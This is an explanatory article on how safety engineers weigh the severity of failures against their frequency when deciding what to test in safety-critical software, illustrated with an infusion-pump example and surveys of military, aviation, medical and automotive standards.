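# Severity versus frequency in deciding what to test in safety-critical software

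## What do severity and frequency mean in software testing?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Some programs, such as those in aircraft, weapons, cars and hospital equipment, can injure or kill people when they go wrong. Testers can't run every input a program might receive, so someone has to decide which cases to try first and how much effort to give each part of the program. Two guides are how often a case comes up in real use (its frequency) and how bad the outcome would be if the software mishandled it (its severity). Safety engineers often rank cases by severity and give little weight to frequency, while reliability engineers, who work on keeping systems running without failure, have tended to start from frequency. The two approaches can rank the same program's cases in opposite orders. Part of the disagreement is about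 words, because "frequency" has at least three meanings in this field and "severity" depends on the kind of harm being counted.

### From fault to accident

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse types in. Suppose the pump's code drops the decimal point when the nurse corrects an entry in one particular way, so that 5.0 millilitres an hour becomes 50.

The defective line of code is a *fault*, in the vocabulary that Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it and produces an *error*, which is a wrong internal state. Here the error is the number 50 in the pump's memory. A *failure* occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service, as when the motor starts to run at 50. Many errors never cause a failure.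 If the nurse retypes the rate before pressing start, the right number overwrites the wrong one. A pump can also fail while doing exactly what its specification says, because the paper counts it as a failure when the specification describes the system's function badly.

The terms *hazard* and *accident* come from safety engineering. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. It calls an accident a "mishap", which it defines as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. (The edition now in force is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), the first amendment of the 2012 text.) In the pump example, the hazard is a patient connected to a line that is delivering a drug ten times too fast, and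 the accident is that the patient stops breathing. The same failure harms nobody if the pump is on a workshop bench with no patient connected.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if a failure led to an accident, regardless of how likely that is. The Department of Defense grades it in four categories. The top one, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, and losses of $10 million or more. The bottom one, "negligible", covers injuries that cause no missed workdays and losses below $100,000. An overdose that could kill belongs in the top category even if it could happen only once in a century. The label "safety-critical" likewise applies to anything that could cause an accident in the top two categories, however unlikely the accident is.

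The same standard defines *risk* as a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will occur. The overdose therefore carries more risk on a ward where nurses correct entries all day than on one where a pharmacist sets the rates in advance, although it is equally severe on both.

A severity scale also requires a decision about which harm to grade. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) lists five severity codes for the flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle. Code 1 stood for severe implications for the vehicle or the crew. Code 2 stood for failures that would affect the ability to complete the mission, which the list marks as "not a safety issue", so a failure that ended a mission could still rank second. Avizienis and colleagues note more generally that people will grade failures by the length of the outage if they care about availability,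 and by the danger to human lives if they care about safety.

An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) gives the example of a telephone service that forwards calls. Fax calls make up 17% of its operations, adding a subscriber makes up 0.05%, and recovery from a hardware failure makes up one in a million. To build such a profile, a team lists everyone and everything that can start an operation, lists the operations, takes the rate of each from system logs or sales data (or guesses if there are none), and divides each rate by the total.

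Musa and Williams count whole operations. The lecture slides *Operational profiles* give a finer definition, a probability density over the entire input space. The difference matters for safety because a profile with a single line for "enter a rate" would not show the one correction that loses the decimal point. "Enter a rate" may be the pump's most common operation, while that correction is among its rarest inputs.

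### Three quantities that all go by the name of frequency

When somebody calls the overdose "rare", the claim could be about any of these:

- the usage frequency, or how often nurses correct an entry in the dangerous way;
- the failure probability, or how often the software goes wrong when they do;
- the chance that a failure ends in harm, which depends on whether a nurse glances at the drip, whether a second alarm sounds, and how much of the drug the patient can tolerate.

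Published figures differ in which of these three they include. An operational profile contains only usage frequencies. In reliability engineering, "failure intensity", which Musa and Williams define as failures per hour or per natural unit such as a telephone call, is usage frequency multiplied by failure probability. "Probability" in the Department of Defense standard means the likelihood of a mishap, so it includes all three. Two engineers can therefore correctly quote very different frequencies for the same overdose.

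Written out, with the inputs sorted into classes numbered *i*, the expected loss is

**L = Σᵢ uᵢ × fᵢ × hᵢ × sᵢ**

where *u* is how often inputs of the class occur (per million uses, say), *f* is the probability that the software fails on one of them, *h* is the probability that the failure leads to harm, and *s* is the severity of that harm as a number. The sum runs over all classes. Schneidewind quotes a shorter ancestor of this formula, "risk exposure", which is the probability of an unsatisfactory outcome times the loss if it comes about. He notes that people often apply it to the management of software projects, where the loss is a late delivery or an overspent budget.

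The longer form is useful because a tester can act on the factors separately. For example, if an overdose happens once per million uses, nurses might make the dangerous correction once per million uses, with the pump failing every time. Or they might make it a thousand times per million uses, with the pump failing on one attempt in a thousand, when the timing of two key presses is unlucky. Patients are equally exposed in both cases, but a tester who thinks of trying that correction finds the fault at once in the first case, while a single try misses it 999 times out of 1,000 in the second. Real faults often look more like the second case. According to Avizienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large and complex software are "elusive", meaning that they are triggered by intricate combinations of the system's internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and can be very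 hard to reproduce.

### Three ways to rank the same faults

Suppose the pump has three faults. One garbles the display, one delays an alarm, and one causes the tenfold overdose. The figures below are invented, the unit of loss is arbitrary, and for simplicity every failure causes the harm listed in its row (so *h* is 1).

| Fault | Failures per million uses | Loss per failure | Expected loss per million uses | Place by frequency | Place by severity | Place by expected loss |
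|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display fault | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Late alarm | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tenfold overdose | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

*Frequency-first ranking* orders test cases by how often the failure occurs in use, which puts the display first on this pump. *Severity-first ranking* orders them by severity and ignores frequency, or uses it only to break ties. Here it reverses the frequency-first list. *Expected-loss ranking* orders them by frequency times loss and puts the late alarm first, which is second on both of the other lists.

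The alarm ranks first by expected loss because late alarms happen 100 times as often as overdoses, while an overdose is rated only 50 times as bad. The overdose would rank first if it were rated more than 100 times as bad, or if it happened three times per million uses instead of once. It would also rank first if nurses caught nine in ten late alarms before they caused harm, because *h* for the alarm would drop to 0.1 and its expected loss to 10,000, level with the display. None of these changes would affect the severity order, which needs only a judgement of which harm is worse. People can usually make that judgement before the pump has treated a single patient. Expected loss needs a number for every factor, and some of those numbers may be little better than guesses.

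It may also be impossible to fill in the column of losses. Avizienis and colleagues describe catastrophic failures as those whose harm is "orders of magnitude, or even incommensurably, higher" than the benefit of correct service. If a death is truly incommensurable with a garbled display, the overdose row has no loss figure to multiply. Severity-first ranking still works in that case, but it doesn't show whether the worst harm is twice as bad as the next or a thousand times as bad.

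The argument for frequency is clearest in a small calculation by Musa and Williams. A system has two operations, A and B, with ten faults in each. A accounts for 90% of use and B for 10%. The team has ten hours, and finding and fixing a fault takes one hour. If the team splits its time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and weighting them by use gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults that customers are likely to meet. If it divides its time in proportion to use, with nine hours on A and one on B, the figure drops to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

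This is correct if every failure does equal harm. But if a failure in B does 100 times as much harm as one in A, the weighted total is 54.5 for the equal split and 90.9 for the split that follows the profile. Spending nine hours on B and one on A lowers it to 18.1. With these numbers, following the profile is worse than splitting the time equally once a failure in B does more than nine times as much harm as one in A, because A is used nine times as often as B.

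In a related complaint about the Shuttle, Schneidewind said he could not see how failure intensity could be a meaningful safety criterion. He granted that it had proved useful in commercial systems for allocating test effort and deciding when to stop testing. For software with lives at stake, he thought it more relevant to predict how many failures remained and to identify the faults that would cause them.

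### How hard to test, and what to test first

Severity bears on two separate decisions, and an argument that is sound for one need not carry over to the other.

The first question is how rigorously to test a component as a whole. The Department of Defense calls this the "level of rigor", meaning the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for sufficient confidence in a software function. Safety standards commonly base this choice on severity. John D. Musa, the engineer who developed the method that Musa and Williams teach, set target failure rates in a table that the lecture slides *SE 350 Software Process & Product Quality* reproduce. Where a failure could cause hundreds of deaths or cost more than a billion dollars, he allowed one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. For one or two deaths, or a cost of around a million dollars, the target was one in a million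 hours. It was one in a thousand hours for a loss of $1,000 and one every hour for a loss of $1.

Musa's scale sets stricter targets for worse failures, but it is based on expected loss rather than severity alone. In every row, the target failure rate multiplied by the cost beside it is about one dollar per hour, so each system is allowed about the same average damage.

Shuttle software managers had to decide how long to test before a flight. Schneidewind reports that their threshold was fewer than one predicted remaining failure. The count could cover only life-threatening failures or failures of every severity, which made the threshold harder to meet.

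The second decision is which cases to test first within a component, once its share of effort is settled. Musa and Williams start from the operational profile, which gives how often each operation occurs. They distribute 500 test cases over the call-forwarding service. The most common kind of voice call gets 105, fax calls get 85, and an audit of the telephone-number database gets 5. Recovery from a hardware failure makes up one operation in a million, so its share is 0.0005 of a test case, which rounds to zero.

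They then correct the result in two steps. First, every operation gets at least one test. Then critical operations, those whose failure would greatly affect human life, cost or the system's capability, get extra weight. The weight is the failure rate they allow the whole system divided by the rate they allow that operation. They allow the system 100 failures per million calls and recovery only 0.025, so recovery's weight is 4,000 and it gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases. Severity enters this calculation as a multiplier on frequency. A tester who ranked operations strictly by severity would test recovery before any of the voice calls.

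The possibility of a fatal overdose is a good reason to give the infusion pump's dose-control software the highest level of rigour. It does not determine whether testers should begin with the occasional correction that loses the decimal point or with the plain entries that nurses make all day. The order hardly matters to patients if the team will run every planned test and fix every fault it finds before the pump ships. It matters when testing stops early, and a later calculation assumes a fixed budget for testing the pump for the three faults.

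## Where did ranking by consequence come from?

Engineers were ranking failures by their consequences before software could hurt anyone. They developed the practice for valves, relays and gyroscopes in weapons and spacecraft, and designers did the ranking on paper, before they had anything to test.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) means going through a design item by item to work out how each could fail and how that would affect the whole system. Histories of the method usually begin with MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure of November 1949, which later writers describe as sorting failures by their effect on the mission and on the safety of people and equipment. Aerospace engineers made FMEA routine in the 1960s. The best-known full version is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality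 Analysis* (1980), or MIL-STD-1629A, which the department withdrew in 1998. Its cover lists the two Navy standards it replaced, from 1974 and 1977, but doesn't mention 1949, so the shared number 1629 is the clearest link to the original procedure.

Suppose an analyst examining the infusion pump's hardware has reached the transistor that switches current to the motor. The analyst has already written down what the pump must do in each mode of use and what counts as a failure, and has diagrammed which parts depend on which. The analyst next lists the transistor's *failure modes*, the observable ways it could fail. The 1980 procedure includes a checklist for this: an item might operate too early, fail to start, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or deliver too little. The analyst then traces each failure mode upwards. If the transistor sticks on, current flows without a break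 (the local effect), the motor runs at full speed (the effect one level up), and the patient receives an overdose (the end effect).

The analyst grades each failure mode by the worst consequence it could have. Category I, "catastrophic", is death or the loss of a whole weapon system, such as an aircraft or a ship. Category II, "critical", is severe injury or major damage that ends the mission. Category III, "marginal", is minor injury or damage that delays or degrades the mission, and Category IV, "minor", is only an unscheduled repair. The analyst also records how an operator would notice the failure and what might compensate for it, proposes a change that would remove it, and lists whatever the designers couldn't fix. The analyst assumes that only one item fails at a time, but if nobody would notice a failure, the analyst must also consider what a second one would do.

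The Department of Defense told contractors to give first priority to eliminating catastrophic (Category I) and critical (Category II) failure modes, regardless of how likely they were. This was largely because the first purpose of the analysis was to find every such failure mode while designers could still remove it. The department complained that analyses often came too late to improve anything.

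Testing had a smaller part in this scheme. Designers who could not remove a Category I or II failure mode had to justify keeping it. The justification covered the design features that made the failure less likely, the tests that verified those features or would detect the failure, the inspections, and the record of similar designs. Severity therefore determined which failures needed evidence from tests, although testing was a fallback for hazards that designers could not remove.

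### The criticality matrix

Probability came in at a second stage, called *criticality analysis*. For each failure mode the analyst could calculate a criticality number:

**C = β × α × λ × t**

Here λ is the part's failure rate, t is the operating time, α is the share of the part's failures that take this form, and β is the analyst's judgement of the chance that such a failure leads to the loss named in its severity category. The result is the expected number of losses of that kind. It matches one term of the expected-loss formula, except that severity remains a category label and is not multiplied in.

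The figures below are invented, and t is one million hours.

| Failure mode | Category | β | α | λ per million hours | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor transistor sticks on, patient overdosed | I | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Motor transistor sticks off, infusion stops | II | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Screen backlight burns out | IV | 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 18 |

Sorting this table by its last column would put the backlight first. *FMECA Criticality Report*, a DSI International help page for analysis software, cautions that these numbers can't be compared across severity classes and so make a poor list of priorities.

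To deal with this, the military procedure used a grid, the *criticality matrix*, with severity along the bottom and probability up the side. The closer a failure mode is to the corner for frequent and catastrophic failures, the more urgent the correction. Analysts without failure rates could use five levels of probability, from A ("frequent") to E ("extremely unlikely"). A failure mode could count as frequent if it made up more than 0.20 of the item's overall probability of failure. Because the levels are relative, the most common failure of an extremely reliable part might still be level A.

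In an appendix, the Department of Defense said that the criticality numbers from this second stage rested on subjective judgements and were fit only to indicate relative priorities. It thought the analysis was probably most valuable for planning maintenance and logistics.

### NASA's list, and the story about Apollo

NASA applied FMEA to all the Space Shuttle's flight hardware and to the ground equipment connected to it. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes how NASA used the results to compile a *Critical Items List*. Engineers put an item in category 1 if the worst-case effect of its failure was loss of life or of the vehicle, in category 2 if it was loss of the mission, and in category 3 otherwise. They added an R if there were redundant units, so a valve whose failure would destroy the Shuttle was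 a 1 if it had no backup and a 1R if a second valve could take over. A separate label, 1S, marked ground equipment whose failure could cause the loss of a life or the vehicle. NASA policy was against flying with critical items, so keeping one required a waiver and a written rationale. Only the R had any bearing on probability, and this gap drew criticism after Challenger broke up in 1986.

A common explanation for the missing probabilities is that NASA had tried calculating them during Apollo and disliked the results, though NASA's own guide to probabilistic risk assessment introduces the episode with the words "Legend has it". In the strongest version, from Jones (2021), *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA analysis put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", and the agency's Administrator, who felt that "the numbers could do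 irreparable harm", ended numerical risk assessment. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, put more of the blame on the calculations. Analysts had used deliberately conservative failure estimates for the subsystems, which produced a chance of mission success so low that it discredited the method.

NASA was still using probabilities several years into Apollo, alongside lists of critical items. In July 1965, NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* set goals for the Moon landing of 0.90 for mission success and 0.999 for crew safety. Engineers had apportioned reliability targets among the three rocket stages, the instrument unit and the two spacecraft, but the figures in the contracts combined to only 0.73 for mission success and 0.96 for crew safety. The contracts therefore allowed for the loss of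 one crew in 25 missions, against a goal of one in 1,000. These figures were targets for contractors to meet, and NASA planned to publish its first predictions for the landing the following quarter. The same report listed the most critical items in each stage of a forthcoming test flight, those whose failure alone would lose the stage or the mission. *Reliability Prediction Activities in the Apollo Program* (White and Hock, 1967) described prediction as work still in progress and concluded that it had helped.

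The story fits the Shuttle better. Jones (2018) writes in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* that NASA designed the Shuttle without risk analysis, assuming that good engineering would make it very safe. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, NASA's managers preferred FMEA and the Critical Items List, though analysts carried out a few small quantitative studies before 1986. NASA made the analysts use its experts' opinions as data. One such opinion, which no formal systems analysis supported, was that a solid rocket booster had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing per flight. NASA did come to rely on severity categories instead of calculated probabilities, but later and less completely than in the story. The claim about the Administrator's motive comes from retellings long after the event.

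### Rules that kept both severity and probability

The US military published its first general standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, on 15 July 1969. Its next revision, *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), graded hazards by severity, in four categories, and by probability, in six levels from "frequent" to "impossible". The Department of Defense considered severity alone generally sufficient early in a design, because the probability of a hazard generally can't be quantified at that stage and the first aim is to design the hazard out. Probability might then help to set priorities among the hazards that remained. This makes sense if the remedy is easy, since a designer who can reroute a fuel line away from a hot engine doesn't need to know how often it would have leaked.

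Civil aviation regulators linked severity to frequency by requiring that the worse a failure condition is, the less probable it must be. US regulators wrote a version of this rule into the airworthiness rules for large aircraft in 1970. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the current limits as one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition, one in 10 million for the next class down, and one in 100,000 for the class below that.

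Rushby gives two derivations of the one-in-a-billion figure. The first assumes 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten failure conditions that could be catastrophic, making 100 in all. If none of these is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour. At exactly that rate the fleet should expect one such event, so the figure is a rough ceiling. The second derivation starts from the record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. A tenth of these were due to system failures, or one per 10 million hours, and dividing that rate among the same 100 conditions again gives one in a billion.

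The regulators also kept a requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

Nuclear regulators at first relied mainly on severity. To license a reactor in the 1960s, US applicants postulated a severe accident, such as a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water, and showed that the plant could withstand it without exposing the public to more than a set dose of radiation. Engineers call these *design-basis accidents*. The calculation did not include how often the pipe might break. Probability mattered earlier, when regulators judged which accidents were "credible". Accidents they judged incredible were not analyzed.

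F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority objected to that division in a 1967 paper on where to site reactors. He proposed plotting every possible accident on a graph by its expected frequency and the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. Any accident above a downward-sloping limit line, now known as *Farmer's curve*, is unacceptable. Unlikely accidents are still included, and a small accident can be unacceptable if it happens often enough. The case for studying smaller, more likely accidents gained support after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

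The slope of the line shows how much extra weight a large accident gets. On logarithmic axes, a slope of −1 means that frequency times release is the same everywhere along the line, so an accident ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. This is the expected-loss rule, with release as the measure of loss. Engineers usually reproduce Farmer's line with a slope of about −1.5, so an accident ten times as large has to be about 32 times as rare. Severity therefore counts for more than it would under the expected-loss rule, but frequency still matters.

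### What changed when software arrived

The numerical versions of these schemes all needed failure rates. In the 1980 military procedure, the failure rate λ for an electronic part came from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, or otherwise from tests and field records of similar equipment. Engineers can measure these rates because parts age and break. Thousands of copies of the same relay fail at different times, and engineers can divide the number of failures by the total hours of operation.

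Software fails because somebody made a mistake in designing or writing it, not because it wears out, and every copy contains the same mistake. The infusion pump that drops a decimal point will do so whenever a nurse makes the correction that triggers the fault, whether on its first day or in its tenth year. A handbook can't list a failure rate for that line of code, and engineers could learn little about it from the record of another manufacturer's pump. The Department of Defense said in 1980 that its FMEA procedure did not apply to software.

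Severity was easier to carry over to software. An engineer can work out what a tenfold overdose does to a patient without knowing whether a transistor or a line of code caused it. The FMEA procedure already let analysts start from a list of functions when they could not list individual parts. Analysts can grade a function such as "deliver the set rate" by the consequences of its failure, whether hardware or software performs it.

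Aviation was early to base software levels on consequence. In 1982 an industry committee issued guidelines called DO-178, which divided software into critical, essential and non-essential and let the amount of verification vary with the category. The 1985 revision, DO-178A, used three numbered levels. DO-178B followed in 1992 with five levels, A to E, matched to the classes of failure condition in the aircraft rules. Level A was for software whose failure could lead to a catastrophic condition. Rushby counts 66 objectives for development and checking at Level A and 28 at Level D.

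He also points out that the guidelines give no argument for why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. The aircraft rules set a tolerable rate for each class of failure condition, such as one in a billion per hour, whereas the software objectives all concern whether the code is correct. Developers must produce more evidence of this for Level A software than for Level D. The aviation rule's probability requirement still applied to the aircraft, but for software the committee had replaced it with a required amount of work.

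The US military took longer to give software a scale of its own. The 1977 revision of MIL-STD-882 counted software as part of a system but provided no separate way to grade it. An amendment in 1987 added tasks for analysing software hazards. In the 1993 revision, MIL-STD-882C, the Department of Defense acknowledged that historical data could not supply the probability that a software function would fail. It offered a separate matrix for software that kept severity but replaced probability with the degree of control the software has over the hazard. Software that runs the pump's motor with no chance for anyone to intervene ranks high on control, and software that only displays a rate for a nurse to check ranks lower. Severity and control together determined how much analysis and testing the software should get.

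## How do safety standards turn severity into test effort?

Most safety standards use levels to convert severity into required work. Engineers judge the worst harm that a software failure could cause, look up the level for that harm, and do everything the standard lists for that level. The level determines how thoroughly to test a component but largely leaves the order of the test cases to the testers. Some standards base the level only on severity and the protection around the software, while others also consider how often a dangerous situation arises.

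### The military's software matrix

The matrix that the Department of Defense introduced for software in 1993 survives, in a revised form, in section 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E. The Department of Defense wrote there that an assessment of software risk "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability", so engineers combine severity with one of five categories of control over the hardware:

1. *Autonomous*: the software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can detect a problem and step in before the accident.
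2. *Semi-autonomous*: the software controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. This category also covers a display that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant*: a person or another device must complete the software's command, and each hazardous condition has several independent protections.
4. *Influential*: the software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
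5. *No safety impact*: the software neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety-related information.

The two judgements together give a *software criticality index* from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
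| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety-specific testing. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

Indices 1, 2 and 3 all require in-depth testing in the same words. A more critical index therefore adds analysis, and the matrix doesn't specify how many tests a team must run or on which inputs. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities published a separate guide to carrying out the tasks, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) still found little in the standard about which measures suit which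 level of risk, and proposed borrowing measures from the car industry.

Protection around the software reduces the required test effort less as the possible harm gets worse. If engineers add an independent device that has time to intervene, the software moves from category 1 to category 2. This relaxes the index from 1 to 2 for a critical hazard but leaves it at 1 for a catastrophic one. Software that only informs an operator still gets an index of 3 if the accident could kill someone.

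The Department of Defense warned that the software matrix "is not an assessment of risk", although it looks like the standard's ordinary risk matrix. The ordinary matrix combines severity with the probability of an accident. A catastrophic, potentially fatal accident drops from high to medium risk if it is "improbable" (generally less than one in a million), which gives it the same rating as a negligible accident that happens frequently. The software matrix has no probability axis, so rarity can't lower the index.

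An index of 1 sets the minimum work that engineers must do before they can judge how much the software adds to the system's risk. It doesn't mean that the software is dangerous. If a programme leaves index 1 work unspecified or incomplete, its engineers must record a high risk. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept the risk. Unfinished work counts as a serious risk at index 2, a medium risk at index 3 and a low risk at index 4.

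This wording is from the 2012 text. The Air Force amendment now in force, Change 1, dates from 27 September 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of Department of Defense slides, that Change 1 carried out the first actions in the department's plan to reduce harm to civilians. They also reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a full revision, MIL-STD-882F.

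### Levels A to E for aircraft software

DO-178C, which the aviation standards body RTCA approved in December 2011, keeps the five software levels of its predecessor, DO-178B. The European version, ED-12C, has the same content. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European aviation regulator EASA, explains how applicants should use the standard. A safety assessment of the aircraft's systems first classifies each function's failure conditions by severity, and this classification determines the software's minimum level. The applicant should then satisfy every objective for that level.

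Companies may propose another method if it is equally safe. EASA also lets them keep using established DO-178B processes for new software if they have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software at the same level or higher. DO-178B and DO-178C are therefore both in use.

*DO-178C Guidance*, by Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing safety-critical software, lists the coverage required at each level. Another Rapita page gives the number of objectives.

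| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As for B, plus modified condition/decision coverage and a check of the compiled code against the source |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As for C, plus every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | As for D, plus every statement and the links between components |
| D | Minor | 26 | Every requirement |
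| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

The biggest increase is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. Going from B to A adds only two, and under DO-178B, by Rushby's count, it added one. The counts understate the difference in effort, because one objective can require far more work than another. At each level, people outside the development team must also do some of the work.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the program's code the tests have exercised. Suppose the infusion pump sounds an alarm if there is air in the line or the pressure is too high, and the motor is running. Testers can execute every statement with one test that sets off the alarm. To cover the decision, they need a second test in which the alarm stays silent. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, requires them to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own.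 Four tests are enough:

| Test | Air in line | Pressure too high | Motor running | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Silent |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Silent |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is air in the line, tests 2 and 3 only in the pressure, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the motor is running. Trying every combination would take eight tests. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC often needs only about eleven tests.

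Rushby thinks MC/DC serves three purposes, only one of which is thorough testing. Developers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the branches in the code. Measuring coverage also reveals code that no requirement leads to and that might do something unintended.

None of these measures depends on usage frequency. A branch that the pump runs every minute needs the same coverage as one that it runs once a year. This protects rare cases, such as the recovery operation that got no tests when Musa and Williams first divided 500 tests by usage. Structural coverage requirements also don't vary with severity within a component. Every branch of a Level A program needs the same coverage, whether it guards against a crash or formats a message.

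Running a branch once may not reveal a fault in it. If the pump has a separate branch for corrected entries, full coverage requires testers to run it at least once. But if the decimal point disappears only when two keys are pressed in quick succession, the branch can pass its test and count as covered with the fault still in it.

Every level above E requires some attention to abnormal inputs. Rapita Systems places the start of robustness testing, which checks how the software handles such inputs, at Level C. But Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, found a robustness objective at Level D, where the finished program must be robust with respect to its high-level requirements.

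Holloway and Graydon, who worked at NASA, tried to write out the safety argument that DO-178C implies but doesn't state. They went through the objectives level by level and looked for the reason each group should be enough. Often they found none in DO-178C or its supporting document. For one group at Level D, they could write only that showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability is sufficient for Level D software, which restates the requirement.

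They also found that the argument depends on a separate safety process. The software team shows that the program meets its requirements, but has to trust other people to have set the right requirements and judged the severity correctly. If those people classify a fatal failure condition as minor, the software team can satisfy all 26 Level D objectives and still have done too little.

### Medical devices and the assumption of failure

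The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, also grades software by severity. In the original 2006 text, software was in class A if it could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Engineers classifying the software must assume a 100% probability that it will fail, so a manufacturer can't put a drug pump's software in a lower class by arguing that its programmers are careful.

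Protection outside the software can lower the software's safety class. Suppose the pump has a mechanical limiter that keeps the flow from exceeding a safe rate. Under the 2006 text, if such a hardware measure reduced the risk to an acceptable level, the software could drop one class, from C to B or from B to A.

Since a 2015 amendment, engineers ask whether a software failure could contribute to a hazardous situation with an unacceptable risk, after taking external controls into account. If not, the software is in class A, whatever the severity of the original hazard. If it could, they choose between B and C by how serious the injury could be. The pump's software can therefore go straight from C to A if the limiter makes the risk acceptable. The limiter has to be outside the software system because, under the standard, engineers assume that a check inside it may fail too.

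Engineers set the software's probability of failure to 1, but they still estimate the chance that a failure leads to harm when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the example, the limiter makes a fatal overdose much less likely to follow from a software failure but doesn't change its severity.

All three classes require planning, requirements and, since the amendment, testing of the complete software system. Class B adds a documented architecture and tests of the units and how they work together. Class C adds a detailed design for each unit and further checks, such as those for fault handling, memory use and boundary values. The standard sets no percentage for structural coverage.

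The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses severity more narrowly, to decide how much documentation a manufacturer must submit. Its 2023 guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, replaced three "levels of concern" with two levels of documentation. Manufacturers should submit "enhanced" documentation if a failure or flaw could present a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, though there is no numerical threshold for "probable". Otherwise, "basic" documentation is enough.

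Unlike engineers using IEC 62304, FDA applicants make this judgement before taking any risk controls into account. The pump with the limiter could therefore be in class A under IEC 62304 and still need enhanced documentation for the FDA. For a basic submission, the manufacturer summarises its testing and includes the system test protocol and report. An enhanced submission adds unit and integration test protocols and reports, and a detailed software design. The manufacturer may have run the same tests in both cases, because the FDA's levels determine which documents it submits.

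In 2025 the FDA finalised *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, which covers software that manufacturers use to make devices and check their quality. It advises manufacturers to test a function more rigorously, such as with detailed scripts, if its failure could foreseeably compromise safety. For other functions, an experienced tester can explore the software without a script. The FDA didn't ask for a probability of failure because it believes nobody can estimate the likelihood of such failures from historical data or modelling.

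### Standards that count how often the danger arises

Car makers use three ratings. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles (second edition, 2018), has them assume a malfunction and then rate each situation in which it would be dangerous:

- severity, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones;
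- exposure, from E1 for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year to E4 for those that arise on almost every drive or take up more than 10% of driving time;
- controllability, from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

A table converts the ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, which means the standard adds no safety requirements to ordinary good practice.

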